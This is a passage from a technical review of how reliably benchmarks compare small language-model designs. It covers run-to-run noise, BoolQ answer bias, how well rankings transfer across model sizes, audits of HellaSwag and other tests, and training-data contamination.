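The true thresholds may be lower. At the other extreme, no question favours either design, so the paired sampling error consists entirely of interaction. That error already accounts for nearly all the variation between runs, and the threshold is 0.8 points with one run of each design and 0.5 with three. The next table gives the thresholds at both extremes and repeats the calculation for a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible if errors on different tests tend to go in the same direction.

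| Standard deviation between runs | Runs of each design | Gap needed, largest interaction | Gap needed, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A real difference must again be about 1.4 times these thresholds to have an 80% chance of being detected. The calculation also treats the standard deviation between runs as known, but a team with three runs has only a poor estimate of it.

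Repeating the training can't remove the part of the error that comes from *D*. If the test happens to contain many questions that suit one design, that design will lead in every run, and only new questions can correct this. A team with several runs and question-by-question results can narrow the range between the two extremes by averaging each question's score over the runs before calculating the paired error.

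Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for planning the number of runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a gap Δ when runs vary with standard deviation σ, each design needs about

2 × [ (1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ ]²

runs. Their own noise was so large that a 6.3-point difference would have required about 11 runs of each configuration and a 3.2-point difference about 40, which they could not afford. In pretraining, with σ = 0.3, a gap of 0.62 points like the one between KDA+ and GDN-2 would need five runs of each design. With σ = 0.5 it would need 14. The formula ignores the finite number of questions, so these numbers are minimums.

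Few teams can afford to train each model several times. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 1,136 hours of GPU time for one 3-billion-parameter run, so five runs each of two designs would take more than 11,000 hours.

### Cheaper substitutes for repeated runs

Giving both versions the same data order can reduce the number of runs needed, because part of the noise then affects them equally. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same seed for each run with the bracket warm-up and its counterpart without it. The gains from the warm-up were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with the three seeds, and they varied less than the baseline scores. With only three pairs, this may be luck. Models with different sets of parameters can't start from the same values, but they can still train on the text in the same order.

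Another way to check a gain is to look for it in several settings. Gao and colleagues tested their metadata method at four model sizes with one text collection, and at one of those sizes with two more collections. The method raised the ten-test average in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. If it had no effect, the chance of six gains out of six would be 1 in 64. These results are better evidence for the method than the standard deviation of 0.1, because each comparison involves two full training runs.

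Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer (2026) report a similar case for a memory design, *Muir*, which modifies GDN-2. They trained both models once at each of four sizes, from 166 million to 1.34 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens per run. Muir's average over eight tests was higher than GDN-2's at every size, by 0.4, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.4 points from the smallest size to the largest. The two smaller gaps are well within the noise and would mean little alone.

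The same experiment gives no such support to one of Muir's components, a gate that adjusts how the model reads its memory. Adding the gate lowered the loss on held-out text at all four sizes. But it lowered the eight-test average at the three smaller sizes, by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 points, and raised it by less than 0.1 at the largest. With only one training run per model, these averages are too noisy to show whether the gate helps or hurts.

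Agreement across model sizes is weaker evidence than agreement across the same number of independent repetitions. Models of every size answer the same questions, so a test that happens to suit one design can favour it at every size.

### BoolQ and the preference for "yes"

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. The right answer is "yes" for 62.2% of the questions, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 62.2%. According to Gangavarapu and colleagues, models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters score close to this rate, and their scores vary a lot from one checkpoint to another.

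A likely reason is that such a model understands too little of the passage to decide, so its answer depends mostly on a general preference for one word over the other. If it says "yes" to a share *p* of the questions, regardless of the right answer, its expected accuracy is

0.622 *p* + 0.378 (1 − *p*).

A model that answers without regard to the passage scores 62.2% if it always says "yes", 50% if it says "yes" half the time and 44% if it says "yes" a quarter of the time. The KDA model that scored 44% in the *KDA+* table may simply have been biased toward "no". A slight change in the probabilities of the two words can flip hundreds of answers. Moving from 44% to 62% adds 2 points to a nine-test average, even if the model understands the passages no better.

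In the terms used above, this is a seed effect and not an interaction, because a single preference shifts the answers to many questions together. Adding more questions does not reduce the effect. BoolQ has over 3,000 questions, and its sampling error of less than one point does not include this variation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a similar shift in logic questions whose answers were true, false or unknown. After a change of seed, one of their models correctly labelled 17% of the true statements instead of 85%, because it had started labelling them unknown. Its results on the false and unknown statements did not change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to a change in which label the model tends to choose, not to a loss of reasoning ability.

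Gangavarapu and colleagues left BoolQ out of their main average and reported its scores, with a nine-test average, in an appendix. This seems sensible for models of this size. Their reason applies equally to every model in the table, and readers can check whether the omission changes the ranking. Dropping a noisy test is harder to defend when a team decides to do it after seeing which model scores better on it.

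## Whether rankings of small models hold for larger ones

Suppose a design leads at 1.4 billion parameters by more than chance in the choice of test questions or in the training run could explain. Its developers usually want to know whether it will still lead at 8 or 70 billion, where they can't afford to train every candidate. They train only the winner of the small-model comparison at the larger size, assuming the ranking will hold.

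Even without noise, one design's lead over another can disappear as the models grow if the leading design gains less from each doubling in size. Suppose one design gains 3.8 points per doubling, as GPT-3 did between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and another gains 3.6. If the second starts half a point ahead, its lead is gone after two and a half doublings, when the models are just under six times their original size.

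### Twenty-five training collections at fourteen sizes

The most extensive studies of this question varied the training text and kept the model design fixed. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections, some filtered or mixed versions of others. They trained 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on each collection with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. A full training run used about 100 tokens per parameter. They scored the models on the ten tests of the *OLMES* standard, which include all of the usual six except LAMBADA.

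Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs that small models put in the same order as large ones:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes / all pairs.

Here is an invented example with four collections:

| Collection | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 |
| B | 38 | 55 |
| C | 37 | 50 |
| D | 33 | 46 |

Four collections make six pairs. Only A and B change places, so the decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

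Ranking the 25 collections by the average score of 150-million-parameter models gave the right order at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of the 300 pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute. Some of the errors are unavoidable because the large models' scores are noisy too. For some collections, the standard deviation between runs at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points on most tests.

A ranking at one size can't show that one collection will overtake another at a larger size. Extrapolation could, in principle, so Magnusson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results from several sizes and ranked the collections by their predicted scores. None of the eight versions they tried beat the single-size ranking for the same compute. Even the most accurate one missed the true scores by 2.6 points on average, which is enough to misorder collections that are a point or two apart.

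Decision accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, however large the gap between the two scores. This is another weakness, which Viola (2026) points out in measures of this kind in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*. A ranking could put the worst of the 25 collections first and still have a decision accuracy of 92%, because if the other 24 are in the right order, only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong. A team that relied on this ranking would pick the worst collection. This is an extreme case, and most real mistakes probably involve collections with similar scores, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

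### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues tried to explain why some tests preserve the order better than others. They used 465 models, including many from *DataDecide*, and 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one run.

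The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. In the example, the small models' scores run from 33 to 40 with a mean of 37, so the signal is 7/37, or 0.19. Suppose the last five checkpoints of model C score 36.6, 37.4, 37.0, 36.4 and 37.6. Their standard deviation is 0.51, so the noise is 0.51/37, or 0.014, and the ratio is about 14.

The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79 across tests, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The 0.79 is probably slightly too high, because Heineman and colleagues tried about twenty measures of spread and kept the one that predicted best.

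### Results by test

The table shows how well 150-million-parameter models predicted the order at 1 billion on each test. The ratios come from the 1-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 49.7 |
| Average of nine *OLMES* tests | 5.4 | 73.3 |

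On WinoGrande, the small models predicted the larger models' rankings no better than a coin toss, as expected when their own scores are close to chance. The nine-test average was a worse predictor than either ARC test. But each row compares a test only with itself, so ARC-Easy's 93% measures how well small models predict which collection will do best on ARC-Easy, not on the other tests.

HellaSwag gives steady scores but separates small models poorly. It has over 10,000 questions, and a model's score barely changes between its last checkpoints. But at 150 million parameters, models score only a little above chance, and the 25 collections produce nearly the same score, so small fluctuations can change their order. Magnusson and colleagues found that decision accuracy on HellaSwag stayed flat over a range of compute and then began to rise. The ratio in the table doesn't show this because it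 is for larger models, which HellaSwag separates better.

ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with about 1/100,000 of the compute that the largest models needed. One likely reason is that several of the collections consist of web pages that a filter rated as educational. Such pages should help more with school science than with captions and how-to articles.

Adding questions to a benchmark does not always improve its rankings, because it doesn't remove seed effects or widen the gaps between the models' true scores. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of six benchmarks and found that the first thousand or so questions helped on all six, but that some benchmarks improved little after that. A subset of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions had a higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has 14 times as many questions. The largest benchmark in the study, with over 30,000 questions written by a language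 model from Wikipedia articles, was noisier than 300 ARC-Easy questions.

### Bits per byte on the right answer

Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes a wrong one, so it misses smaller improvements. Heineman and colleagues replaced it with bits per byte, calculated on the right answer alone:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(right answer | prompt) / length of the right answer in bytes.

Suppose the right ending of a HellaSwag item is 60 bytes long. One model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, which is 1 bit per byte, and a better model gives it 2⁻⁵⁴, which is 0.9 bits per byte. If both models give a wrong ending 0.85 bits per byte, both get the question wrong, and the second model's advantage appears only in bits per byte.

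| Test | Ratio with accuracy | Ratio with bits per byte | Decision accuracy with accuracy | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7 | 75.0 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7 | 62.3 |

The change helps most on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, less on BoolQ and ARC-Challenge, and hardly at all on ARC-Easy and PIQA. BoolQ's ratio rises to 64.8, as high as ARC-Easy's, but the small models' ranking is still wrong for more than a third of the pairs. The ratio measures how clearly models differ at one size, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee that their order will hold at another.

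The formula behind these gains uses the same score at both sizes, so HellaSwag's 95% means that bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts bits per byte at 1 billion. That figure doesn't show whether bits per byte at the smaller size also predicts accuracy at the larger one, which a team that cares about accuracy needs to know.

Magnusson and colleagues tested this with a similar measure, the average probability of the right answer. On HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, it predicted more than 80% of the accuracy rankings at 1 billion parameters from 0.01% of the compute, roughly what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model. This measure predicts better than accuracy when the small models use very little compute. Accuracy tends to predict better once they use more than about a tenth of the larger models' compute, probably because the probabilities they give the wrong answers matter by then.

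### Averaging checkpoints and dropping subtasks

Another remedy, which requires no extra training, is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues used 60-million-parameter models to predict the order of 1-billion-parameter models, averaging five checkpoints at both sizes. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 69% to 71% with bits per byte and from 62% to 77% with ordinary scores. But when models were ranked by accuracy, decision accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points on the five individual tests discussed here, and fell by one point on the nine-test average. Averaging helps more consistently when a team stops runs early and must predict which model would have finished ahead.

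They also tried keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. The discarded subjects may have worse questions. An earlier audit found errors in at least 5% of questions in 20 subjects, and 10 of those were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance would put about 7 there, so the link is weak. They appear to have chosen the subjects and measured the gain on the same models, in which case the gain might be smaller for new models.

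### Reversals that are not noise

Some training choices suit small models but harm larger ones. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how often to repeat a limited text. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, the loss was lower with 24 repetitions by 0.139, a large difference. Larger models can memorise more, so they probably overfit repeated text sooner.

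The learning rate used to train the small models also affects whether their rankings hold for larger ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) ranked training texts with three kinds of small model and compared the rankings with those from larger models. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three kinds at much lower rates. A team that trains its small models at the usual rates could therefore get the wrong order even with good tests and plenty of questions.

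### From training text to architecture

*DataDecide* and the study by Heineman and colleagues can't show how often a ranking of designs will hold, because the models trained on their 25 collections all share one design. Some of the collections also differ greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank than variants of one architecture. Both studies put worked examples in the prompt, so their figures are not zero-shot, and neither includes LAMBADA. As *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues, small experiments alone can't show that their results carry over, so the larger models have to be trained too.

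In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Transformer and 19 modified ones at 1.2 billion parameters, then repeated 12 of the modifications at 3 billion, with about 23 billion tokens per run. Their 12 tests include the usual six. The table shows gains over the standard model, in points, for the seven modifications that helped at the smaller size and finished training at the larger.

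| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion | Gain at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick (sets weak attention weights to zero) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| QK-Norm (rescales the vectors that attention compares) | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm (adds rescaling around each sublayer) | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ReLU² (a simpler feed-forward layer) | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention (plays down distracting tokens) | 0.45 | 1.07 |
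| QK-Norm with GeGLU (another feed-forward layer) | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | 0.23 | 1.18 |

All seven modifications still helped at 3 billion parameters, but their order changed almost entirely. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the one that had been sixth rose to first. Only 7 of the 21 pairs kept their order, a decision accuracy of 33%. With so few models, this result is compatible with a random order, and noise is the likely cause. Three runs of the standard model at 1.2 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so most of the gaps between neighbours in the table are too small to be meaningful.

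The seven-out-of-seven agreement on which modifications help is also less impressive than it looks, because all the gains at 3 billion parameters are measured against the same single run of the standard model. If that run scored low by chance, every gain looks too large.

Adding the standard model and two modifications that failed badly at both sizes raises the decision accuracy to 31 of 45 pairs, or 69%. The added pairs are easy to rank, so the increase shows how much decision accuracy depends on which models are compared. A decision accuracy of 80% among very different collections does not imply 80% among designs that are half a point apart.

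Training collapsed at 3 billion parameters for three other modifications. Two of them had already done worse than the standard model at 1.2 billion. The third, HybridNorm, moves the rescaling step in the feed-forward part of each layer. It had ranked second at 1.2 billion, and its gain was one of only two that survived a correction for multiple comparisons. At 3 billion, its training collapsed with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate for everything, so a lower one might have prevented the collapse.

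### Differences that appear or fade with more training

Training small models for longer can also change which differences show up in a comparison. When Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, adding Canon layers to a standard Transformer had no clear effect. In a follow-up, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of better text. The worst Transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them in all four combinations of size and training length. Allen-Zhu can't say whether the extra tokens or the better text caused the change.

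The table shows each model's average score on 13 tests after training on 1 trillion tokens. GLA and GDN are modified versions with a smaller output gate. For each test, the average uses the model's best score from two or three learning rates.

| Design | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 | 62.3 | 66.9 |
| Transformer with Canon | 58.9 | 63.8 | 67.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
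| Mamba-2 with Canon | 58.1 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| GLA | 56.9 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| GLA with Canon | 59.7 | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| GDN | 58.0 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| GDN with Canon | 59.4 | 64.2 | 68.2 |

Without Canon layers, GLA scores below both the Transformer and Mamba-2 at the smallest size, 1.3 billion parameters, but above both at the two larger sizes. A team that tested only the smallest size would have dropped GLA. GLA trails the Transformer by 0.8 points at that size and leads it by 0.7 at the other two, but this pair is not fully matched, because GLA trained on longer passages at the two smaller sizes and in smaller batches. The comparison with Mamba-2 is better controlled, since the two models had the same memory size and trained on identical batches. GLA trails Mamba-2 by 1.2 points at the smallest size, then leads it by 0.6 and 0.3 at the larger ones.

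Leaving out ties, 19 of the 26 pairs in the table (73%) have the same order at 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. Several of the seven reversals involve gaps of a few tenths of a point, which may be noise.

Other gains shrink as models grow. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) proposed a way for layers to share information. The method reduced loss slightly at 350 million parameters, and by less with a larger model or longer training. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), hybrids and a pure Transformer had almost the same loss on ordinary text throughout. Their large differences on long texts shrank with more training, so a short run would have exaggerated them.

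Companies that built hybrids at full scale have reached different conclusions. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves of loss against compute and found that hybrids stayed ahead of pure attention. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that the company's small hybrids matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but a larger one had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. MiniMax's later model, M2, uses full attention in every layer.

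The company also compared full attention with a different hybrid, in which some layers attend only to nearby text. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, results on ordinary benchmarks were mixed, and both versions scored 99 on two retrieval tests with 32,000 tokens of text. On a test of finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid scored 72.

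## Audits of the questions themselves

A lead can hold up with more questions, more training runs and larger models, and still come from something other than the ability the test is said to measure. A test that does measure that ability has construct validity. HellaSwag has the most detailed audit of the six tests, and the results are poor.

### Faults in HellaSwag's questions

Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation split. For each question, they gave Gemini the context, the four endings, the intended answer and a list of possible faults to mark. The table shows the percentage of questions with each fault, overall and by source.

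| Fault | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context has grammatical errors or typos | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| Context is incoherent | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Right ending has grammatical errors or typos | 24.1 | 17.3 | 27.3 |
| Right ending makes no sense in context | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| A wrong ending has grammatical errors or typos | 68.6 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| A wrong ending is nonsense in itself | 85.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
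| More than one ending fits equally well | 8.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| A different ending fits best | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

One of the nonsensical endings recommends a choice of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. Current models can easily reject endings like this.

Two people then annotated 100 of the questions. On grammar and typos, Gemini's labels matched each person's on 69% to 82% of the questions, about as often as the two people's labels matched each other. The 85.1% figure for nonsensical endings is much less certain. Gemini's labels matched one person's on 79 questions and the other's on 47, and the two people agreed on only 40, so what counts as nonsense evidently depends on the reader. The 8.0% figure is even less certain, because Gemini's lists of equally good endings had almost nothing in common with either person's. Chizhov and colleagues considered this category too subjective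 to use in their later analysis.

The 1.1% in the last row may be too low because Gemini had the intended answer and nearly always chose it. The two people disagreed with Gemini's choice of best ending on 11 and 5 questions, though some of those disagreements could be human mistakes.

These faults affect scores in both directions. Pythia-1B answers 45% of all the questions correctly, but only 34% of those with an error in the correct ending, because a typo makes a text less probable regardless of its meaning. It answers 48% correctly when the errors are in the wrong endings.

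### Removing the context

If HellaSwag tests whether a model knows what happens next, a model should do badly when it can't see what happened before. Chizhov and colleagues tested this on ten models as follows:

1. They ran the normal test, taking the ending with the highest average log-likelihood per token as the model's answer.
2. They deleted the context, including its topic label, and had the model choose again from the endings alone.
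3. They put "Lorem ipsum" filler text where the context had been and repeated the test.
4. They compared the choices question by question. If the model chose the same ending with and without the context, they counted this as agreement, whether the ending was right or wrong.

On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same when the context was missing. (This average also includes a version of the test in which two larger models read all four options and wrote down a number.) The results for Pythia-1B, in percent of questions, were as follows:

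| Result compared with the normal test | Context removed | Filler text |
|---|---|---|
| Same ending, right | 32 | 26 |
| Same ending, wrong | 39 | 30 |
| Right only with the real context | 14 | 19 |
| Right only without it | 5 | 10 |
| Two different wrong endings | 10 | 15 |

Adding the first and fourth rows shows that Pythia-1B's accuracy is 37% with no context and 36% with filler in place of the real context. Guessing would give 25%, so Pythia-1B scores 12 points above guessing with no context, compared with 20 points normally.

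Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context is not decisive in most questions. This fairly describes the choices, but it doesn't show that the models ignore the context. The real ending is often both the best-written option and the one that fits the context. In those cases, a model that uses the context perfectly will choose the same ending as a model that isn't given it.

SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, had the same problem. When Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) removed the context from SWAG in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, BERT still chose the right ending 70.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% with the context. BERT had been trained on SWAG questions, but the models in the HellaSwag audit had no training for the test and presumably chose the endings that looked most like ordinary English.

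Missing context matters for comparing models if it changes their order. The no-context accuracies in the next table come from the published breakdowns, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 |
| Granite 3.1 1B | 62 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 44 |
| Pythia 1B | 45 | 37 |
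| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42 | 32 |
| PleIAs 1B | 41 | 34 |

Only the last two models change places when the context is removed. Llama leads Pythia by 17 points with the context and by 10 without it, so more than half of the lead doesn't depend on the context. HellaSwag ranks these models largely by how well they recognise plausible English. However, the models that do this well also gain more from the context. The top five gain at least 15 points, and the others gain at most 10. The ranking is therefore informative, even if "commonsense reasoning" is a poor description of what the benchmark measures.

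### Longer answers

The average log-likelihood per token tends to be higher for longer endings, because the first few words of a text are the hardest to predict and a long ending has more easy words after them. Dividing the total log-likelihood by bytes instead of tokens leaves a similar bias. Llama 3.2 1B answers 72% of questions correctly when the correct ending is the longest and 59% when it isn't.

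This preference can't explain why models score above chance when the context is removed. The right ending is the longest in 23% of questions and the shortest in another 23%, so a program that always chose the longest would do slightly worse than chance. The preference helps on some questions and hurts on others, which makes the score depend less on the content of the endings.

### PIQA and WinoGrande

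Chizhov and colleagues ran the same checks on two more of the six tests, using Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.

| Test | Chance | Full question | Context removed | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 52.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

In PIQA, the model got 77.1% of the questions right with the goal removed, only 9 points less than with it. This result is less damaging than the one for HellaSwag, because some solutions, such as cutting wood with a spoon, are bad whatever the goal is, and recognising that takes the kind of physical knowledge PIQA is meant to test. A separate check found grammatical errors in 34% of PIQA's wrong solutions and 13% of its right ones, which may give some answers away.

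On WinoGrande, accuracy fell to chance, as it should when only two names or nouns are left to choose between. But the full score of 58.9% is surprisingly low, since the much older LLaMA 2 7B scores 69.2%. The audit probably didn't use the evaluation harness's partial scoring, so its result may not apply exactly to the WinoGrande scores in published tables.

Trichelair and colleagues tested partial scoring on the original Winograd sentences. They swapped the two candidates in 131 sentences where this reversed the right answer, so that "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" became "Janie did not pass the ball to Emma". A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters scored 67.9% before the swap and 61.8% after it, and changed its answer only 63% of the time. In the other cases it kept choosing the same name, which suggests that the names influenced its answers. WinoGrande's filtering removed many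 such regularities, so the effect may be smaller there.

### Rewriting the questions

Another way to check a test is to ask about the same situation in a different form. For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote seven variants of each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. Some variants rephrase the context, or ask for the cause of an event or the right order of the sentences. Others change the context so that a different ending becomes right, or ask what a person will *not* do.

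People scored about 96% on both the English originals and the variants. All 41 language models did worse on the variants. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, for instance, fell from 59.6% to 39.1% in English. Some rankings also changed. InternLM2.5-7B led Qwen2.5-7B by 3.9 points on the English originals but trailed it by 3.0 on the variants. The 3.9-point gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce with about 800 questions, while the 3.0-point gap was measured on seven times as many.

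These results are hard to apply to small base models, because the format of the variants may cause much of the drop. In one example, a woman grips a barbell, the question asks what she will not do, and the right answer is the nearly meaningless "swings and lands in her arms". Scoring by log-likelihood penalises an improbable phrase even when it is the right answer. Models averaged 9% on this type of variant, far below chance.

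The variants also separate small models poorly. From the Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 1.5 billion, the score rises by 7.4 points on the English originals but only 1.4 on the variants. A researcher comparing two small model designs would learn little from switching to *HellaSwag-Pro*, even though it shows that a high HellaSwag score doesn't imply a general understanding of everyday events.

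### Test material in the training text

A model's training data may also include the questions or the texts they came from. HellaSwag draws on WikiHow and LAMBADA on novels, and the Pile contains web pages and books. EleutherAI did not remove test questions from the Pile before releasing it.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile and several web collections for exact copies of test questions. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the collection. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in the Pile and in DCLM-baseline, a much larger collection of filtered web pages. The table includes OpenBookQA because many papers add it as a seventh test.

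| Test | The Pile | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.5 | 32.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 |

By this measure, the Pile is nearly free of contamination from four of the six tests. The search did not cover the other two, PIQA and LAMBADA. The best available figure for LAMBADA comes from a different training collection. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, reports that 1,125 of the 5,153 test passages shared a run of words with the model's training text.

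A looser definition gives a very different picture. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, looked for runs of just eight tokens that occur in both the question and the training text. For Pythia-1.4B on HellaSwag, they counted a question as contaminated if such runs covered more than about a fifth of it. They then estimated the effect on the score:

estimated gain = accuracy on the whole test − accuracy on the uncontaminated questions.

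Singh and colleagues found significant gains from contamination for Pythia on HellaSwag and PIQA. Across the tests where they found an effect, the gains for Pythia models ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Brown and colleagues concluded in 2020 that contamination made little difference to GPT-3, but they looked for longer matches. Singh and colleagues argue that this method misses many of the contaminated questions that affect scores.

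The estimated gains are probably too high, because Singh and colleagues chose the threshold for each model and test that gave the strongest statistical effect. Questions that share phrases with the training text may also be easier, since common phrases are easier to predict. Learning common phrases from millions of pages is part of learning English, and Singh and colleagues doubt that all these matches should count as contamination when a test is scored by log-likelihood.

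Retraining a model without the suspect text avoids this problem. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM-baseline collection, removed passages that contained a HellaSwag or MMLU question together with one of its answer options, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model's scores on the two tests did not fall. Copied questions therefore don't seem to explain the good HellaSwag scores of models trained on that collection, though the experiment didn't test the effect of shorter matches or of WikiHow pages in general.

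Exposure to WikiHow in general may matter more than copies of particular questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, splits HellaSwag scores by source. OLMo-2-1B leads the 1.5-billion-parameter Gaperon-Young by 18.6 points on the WikiHow questions but by only 10.9 on the video captions. The Gaperon team found exact copies of 19% of the WikiHow questions, with their correct endings, in OLMo 2's training text. OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on these than on WikiHow questions overall, but the other models in the table also scored higher on them, by 1.6 points on average. The 2.7-point difference would add only about 0.4 points to OLMo-2-1B's HellaSwag score, far too little to explain its lead. The rest could come from seeing more pages in WikiHow's style or from being a better model, and these scores can't distinguish between the two.

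The split also shows that a narrow HellaSwag lead can mean little. CroissantLLM is 0.3 points ahead of Gaperon-Garlic overall but 0.5 points behind on the video captions.

### When both models have the same advantages

None of this necessarily invalidates a matched comparison. Pythia and Mamba trained on the same text and answered the same faulty questions, so their scores could both be misleading while the gap between them is roughly right. A simple formula shows when this works. Suppose a share *c* of the questions overlaps with the training text, and the overlap raises the accuracy of models A and B on those questions by *g*_A and *g*_B. Then

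measured gap = gap without exposure + *c* (*g*_A − *g*_B).

If both models benefit equally, the last term is zero. If they trained on different texts, *c* differs too, and the formula no longer applies. This is a danger with ARC, because about 1.5% of its questions are copied in the Pile and more than 30% in DCLM-baseline.

Even when two models share their training text, one may memorise more of it. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 did 11% better on contaminated ARC questions than on clean ones, and the 7-billion-parameter version did 6% better. On HellaSwag the advantages were 6% and 5%. By contrast, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates nearly equal gains from contamination on PIQA for Meta's three model sizes, at 8.5, 7.9 and 8.1 points. Both studies compare models of different sizes, and two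 designs of the same size may differ less. But designs can also differ in how quickly they learn from text seen only a few times, which could affect memorisation.

The possible effect of memorisation on a suite average is small. Suppose it adds 5 points to one model's HellaSwag score and 6 points to the other's. The gap on HellaSwag grows by 1 point, and the gap in the six-test average grows by 0.17. Memorisation alone would produce a one-point lead in the average only if the differences in gains added up to 6 points across the six tests. It could explain a lead of a few tenths of a point, but it is unlikely to explain Mamba's lead of more than four points over Pythia.

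Putting the same known questions into the training text of both designs would test directly whether one gains more from the same exposure. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes a suitable procedure. The researchers inserted questions from seven tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, into the training text 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and kept 10,000 other questions out of it for comparison.

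Faulty questions mostly make gaps smaller. If 8% of HellaSwag's questions have several good endings and the choice among them is arbitrary, a lead of 5 points on the sound questions becomes 4.6 on the whole test. Sensitivity to length could move the gap either way. Two designs may predict text equally well overall, but one may be better at the start of a sentence and the other better later. The design that is better later would favour long endings more. Since the right ending is the longest about as often as it is the shortest, many of the changed answers should cancel out.

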